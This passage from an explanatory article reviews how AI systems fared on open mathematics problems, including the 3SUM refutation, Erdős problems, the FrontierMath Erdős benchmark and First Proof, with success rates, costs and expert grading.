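The experiment also gave the models more help than the notes alone, because the experimenter already knew the answer and could attach the right paper by Coppersmith. The internal model had to find both the approach and the paper's method without help. It is harder to tell whether the internal model is much more capable, because it probably also worked for much longer than the models in the experiment. The public models might have succeeded without the notes if they could have used 16 million tokens.

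People and agents soon made the proof shorter. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karingula and Lovett used swarms of agents to cut the explanation of the central algorithm from about 18 pages to seven. Chan and colleagues found a different algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages in all and uses no matrix multiplication.

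The method relies on the fact that adding two binary numbers involves no carrying if they never have a 1 in the same place. For example, in 0101 + 1010 = 1111, the 1s in the sum are the 1s of the two numbers combined. This turns a question about sums into one about combining sets, for which fast methods already exist. Most pairs of numbers do share a 1 in some place, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random and repeats the process until any solution is likely to have appeared at least once without overlaps.

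Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open the versions of the problem that ask whether four or more numbers add up to zero. With this simpler route, Chan and colleagues also beat the conjectured limit for every odd count from five up. They adapted a technique for combining sets that was published in 2010.

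## The Erdős problems, where attempts were counted

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many open problems its model failed on before refuting the 3SUM hypothesis. Several groups have published such numbers for the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, and offered prizes ranging from $10 to thousands of dollars.

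### Why a problem stays open for 50 years

Thomas Bloom started collecting these problems on a website in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. They were scattered over more than 1,000 papers, and nobody had gathered them all. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them unsolved.

The number of years an Erdős problem has been open doesn't show how many people have tried to solve it. Some of his questions became central to whole fields, and dozens of mathematicians have published partial results on them, while others appeared once in a paper and were forgotten. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the obscure ones and leave a core of hard problems. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before most of the work with AI, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", in some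 cases because someone had rediscovered or verified an old proof.

Terence Tao, who started a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, warns that the problems differ enormously in difficulty and that the label "open" is provisional, because nobody has searched the literature thoroughly for every problem. He also warns that some problems are worded in a way that accidentally allows a trivial answer Erdős never intended, and that people seldom report their failures, so the record can't be used to calculate a success rate. According to the record, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 problems to "solved" in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding solutions that already existed.

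### From old papers to new proofs

In October 2025, Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but he later deleted the announcement. The claim grew out of this kind of search. Mehtaab Sawhney had typed one of the problems into the model, and it replied with a reference to a paper. Sawhney and Mark Sellke then used the model to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. These results could save people months of work on problems that had already been solved, but they weren't evidence that the model could solve an unsolved one.

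Kevin Barreto and Liam Price made a similar mistake that December. They had been giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems, and on Christmas morning Barreto posted its proof of problem 333, calling it the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

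By January 4, 2026, the pair had a solution to problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Aristotle, a separate AI tool, confirmed the logic. The pair's success depended partly on how they prompted GPT-5.2. It made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem seem easier than it was. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated this until the result looked workable. He says he can't verify the proofs himself, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians who can.

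Most of the new results in early 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates like these, who used commercially available models. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to check a proof now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. Nobody can count such users' failed attempts either, since anyone can try a problem without reporting it.

### The unit distance problem

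On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a result on a problem that many mathematicians had tried to solve. Erdős posed it in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A 10×10 square grid of points spaced one unit apart has 180 pairs of points at distance 1. If the grid shrinks until a chess knight's move has length 1, there are 288 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can have many more such pairs than a suitably scaled grid, where the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Most mathematicians believed him. OpenAI's unreleased model found arrangements with many more, using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the question.

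Nine mathematicians checked the proof and commented on it in a companion paper. Tim Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation." People improved on the result within weeks, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

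This problem had not stayed open only through neglect. *A Discovery by Accident?*, by vzocca, points out that Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on April 16, five weeks before the announcement. Bloom published the list partly to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were trivial puzzles.

OpenAI said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, but gave no success rate for the collection. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented "a selection of ten results", three of them on Erdős problems, again without a success rate. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

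### The first counts

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a public database of language models' attempts on Erdős problems to record failures as well as successes. The data suggests a success rate of 1% to 2%. Even at that rate, one attempt at each of the more than 600 open problems would yield between six and 13 solutions, enough for a steady supply of announcements.

A team of 24 researchers led by Google DeepMind made a more systematic attempt in December 2025. They ran an agent built on Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The agent checked its own answers and discarded most of them, and people then graded the rest. These are the verdicts on the 200 candidate solutions that the graders could clearly classify:

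| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a misreading of the question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct and new | 4 | 2% |

The four new solutions are 0.6% of the 700 problems. After the agent had checked its own work, experts still had to read about 50 candidates for each new solution.

In May a different Google DeepMind team, Tsoukalas and colleagues, ruled out wrong proofs by having the agent write everything in Lean. They ran it on all the Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean, and reported that it had resolved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 cost $300, the average cost per success was nearly $12,000, counting the failures.

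Adamczewski and Bloom examined the nine results. The 353 items were formal statements, not separate problems, and included parts and variants of the same question. The agent resolved nine statements, which belong to seven problems. It settled four of these problems beyond dispute, one of them by disproving a weaker claim than Erdős's, which is a stronger result than disproving his. In a fifth problem, "density" could have any of several definitions. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. It also settled two of the three parts of a sixth problem and a variant of the seventh, but both problems remain open.

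So nine is the right count of statements but too high a count of problems. The choice of problems is a bigger limitation, because Tsoukalas and colleagues took whatever volunteers had formalised, whether well known or forgotten.

### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

Bloom had criticised people for treating his list as a benchmark, because its problems vary widely in difficulty and importance. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026.

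The selection has 68 conjectures, about a tenth of the list's open problems. An agent can succeed by proving or disproving a conjecture. Nobody knows in advance which are true, so a benchmark that accepted only proofs would contain an unknown number of impossible tasks.

The agent works without internet access but has mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. When it submits a proof, only the Lean text leaves its computer. A checker on a separate machine confirms that the theorem matches the benchmark's word for word, that the agent hasn't changed any definition the theorem depends on, and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without the check on definitions, an agent could, for example, redefine "prime" to make a conjecture about primes trivially true.

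The checker can't verify that a Lean statement matches the problem Erdős meant. Fifty of the statements came from Google DeepMind's public library. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI admits that errors may remain and was looking for more experts to check the statements.

Requiring a proof in Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could simply cite, so it had to be proved from scratch. An agent that found the same argument during the benchmark would probably have run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

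### Two out of 68

Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1) solved none of the conjectures.

Astra had more money than Epoch AI intended. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so the test used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore recalculated every cost and excluded a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405. Including it would have made the score three out of 68, or 4.4%. The failures still count, since an attempt that failed with $545 would also have failed with $300. But recalculation can't correct for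 how the wrong prices may have affected Astra's work, because its budget tool still showed about $140 left when it had actually spent $300.

If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar ones, Astra's two successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10% for its success rate. For each of the other four models, which solved none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of just over 4%. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better. If Astra and one of the other models were equally good and had solved two conjectures between them, there would be about a one in four chance that Astra had solved both.

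The real uncertainty is larger because the conjectures are not independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and one new idea might settle several of those at once. Three others are competing answers to the same question about colouring the plane, so a proof of one would disprove the other two.

### Trying again

Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, some with bigger budgets and different set-ups. These attempts don't count towards the benchmark score. In total, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

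| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks that two colours almost suffice for | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
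| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The repeated attempts are much better evidence than the score that Astra can do something the other models can't. Not counting the benchmark run, Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all eight attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models had one attempt at each problem, and all eight attempts failed. Luck is very unlikely to explain that difference.

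They also show that 3% is a poor estimate of Astra's chance of solving any particular conjecture. Its chance is close to 100% on two of them and seems to be somewhere in the middle on three more. Epoch AI completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and none of those 172 attempts succeeded. More attempts therefore add fewer solutions than the average rate would suggest, as with the programming agents that kept fixing the same bugs.

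That makes additional solutions expensive. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, the figure Adamczewski and Bloom give. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. Astra had already disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, though over budget, so the extra attempts added only problems 548 and 571. Epoch AI didn't systematically vary the budget and the number of attempts, so better-planned spending might get more for the same money.

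Repeated solutions to a problem did not always use the same argument. Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem essentially identical.

### What Astra proved

Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks for sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of 2, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. So does the set 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best construction before Astra's got the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small if n is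 large enough, which disproves the conjecture.

The solution to problem 548 is the easiest to follow. The problem dates from 1962 and concerns trees, which are connected networks without loops. The conjecture is that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every possible tree on k points, if n is at least k. With k = 4, for instance, the limit is n links. A collection of separate triangles has exactly n links and no connected piece with four points, so the limit can't be lower.

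Astra's proof counts one quantity in two ways. The quantity is the number of points linked to the first point when the n points are placed in a row, added up over all n! possible orders. Each link contributes 2(n − 1)! to the total, because either of its ends can come first and the remaining n − 1 points can follow in any order. With m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!.

Astra also showed, by building up the tree step by step, that the total is at most (k − 2)n! plus a term that counts copies of the tree. If the network contains no copy, that term is zero and

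2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a network with more links must contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". A standard collection of Erdős's problems on networks had called the problem one of the most tantalising in its area, and many mathematicians had proved special cases.

So a famous problem can have a short solution that everyone missed, and an agent can find it. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and experts will need time to work out how it relates to the large body of earlier work.

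### Comparing the counts

The three systematic tests give these success rates:

| Test | What the agent attempted | New results | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 700 problems marked open | 4 | 0.6% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | 68 hard conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |

The rate barely changed between May and August, but the problems became far harder, so the percentages alone don't show most of the progress. The same will happen with any list of open problems from which people remove the solved ones, because the easy problems are solved first.

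The 3% figure also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI reported that 17 of the 68 conjectures, or 25%, had been solved by October 29. Five of these were the ones Astra had solved for Epoch AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October 6 release, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted.

OpenAI got these results without spending enormous sums on each problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000, a range that includes Epoch AI's $300.

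The 25% is still not comparable to the 3%. It counts solutions by anybody, with any number of attempts. OpenAI also used a stronger internal model, which could write its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and only 42% of the results in the release came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, the company withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. It published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't see how the others were produced.

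Epoch AI keeps testing new models on the 68 conjectures. The models it had tested by late October had no training data from after June 2026, so they could not have learned the solutions. Fair comparisons of later models will have to leave out the solved conjectures, which will make the set smaller and harder.

### Seven out of ten on unpublished problems

First Proof's second batch, from June 2026, gave a very different result. Abouzaid and colleagues tested four systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and at least one system solved seven of them.

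Thirty experts graded the answers, with two or three assigned to each. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The experts counted fixing a mathematical gap as a minor revision only if they were confident that a specialist could fill the gap and that nobody would need to check the fix.

| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
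|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced no answer to one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. Technical faults also disrupted Momus, so it can probably do better than its score. In all, 17 of the 39 answers passed (44%), and only five of those were essentially flawless.

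The 70% is therefore the chance that at least one of four systems succeeds, not the success rate of any of them. A mathematician who used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone would have got correct answers to five of the ten problems, and with so few problems the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 19% to 81%. The mathematician would also have had to work out which five were correct. On the problem about randomly driven equations, ChatGPT's answer was presented as complete but misquoted a published theorem at the key step. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error.

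The pass mark didn't always require a complete solution either. One problem asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The contributors could prove it only for p up to 10^-46, and they suspect that the full answer is as hard as a conjecture open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for other values, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and found counterexamples for most values above 1/3. The referees passed this partial answer as correct and partly new.

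But the organisers had made the set harder than a random collection of such problems. In April the contributors tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether an AI system could solve it. Two mathematicians had worked on a problem about lattices for four to five months, and two systems solved it without errors. Every system failed on a problem in metric geometry that had taken its contributor about two weeks, at a third of his working time. For a problem about matroids, which generalise the idea of independence in geometry, the contributors had guessed that a good AI system had a 40% to 50% chance of completing the hardest step, but none of the four systems completed it.

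### Why 3% and 70% do not conflict

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch, while a pre-release version of the same model solved two of Bloom's 68 conjectures. A difference in models therefore can't be the main reason for the gap. Spending can't explain it either, because Astra's answers for First Proof cost $3.60 per problem, while the limit for each conjecture was $300.

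| | First Proof, second batch | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Does a solution exist? | Yes, in at most eight pages | Nobody knew |
| Form of the answer | Ordinary mathematical writing | Lean |
| Judge | Two or three experts | Proof checker |
| Headline result | 7 of 10, by any of four systems | 2 of 68, by the best model |
| Best single system | 6 of 9 | 2 of 68 |

Most of the difference probably comes from how the problems were chosen. First Proof uses problems that a mathematician has already solved, usually within days or months, with a proof of at most eight pages. The problems in FrontierMath Erdős were chosen because they are still open and look hard, in most cases after decades of attention from mathematicians. Some of these conjectures may have no short proof, and in principle a few might be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms, in which case no agent could succeed.

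The need for a formal proof must also account for some of the difference, but nobody has measured how much. Someone could find out by having an agent solve First Proof's problems in Lean, or by asking experts to grade its informal arguments for the Erdős conjectures. In some ways Lean is less strict than First Proof's referees, since it accepts a badly explained proof without citations, while they marked answers down to minor revisions for missing references.

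First Proof is the better guide for a mathematician who needs a lemma, a small result used to prove a larger one, because most lemmas resemble its problems. The lower rate is a closer estimate for someone deciding whether to spend money on a famous conjecture, though newer models have probably raised it.

Both tests give the agent an exact statement to prove, so neither measures the ability to find a good question. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this work at least as important as proving theorems, but have not yet proposed a concrete way to test whether an AI system can do it.
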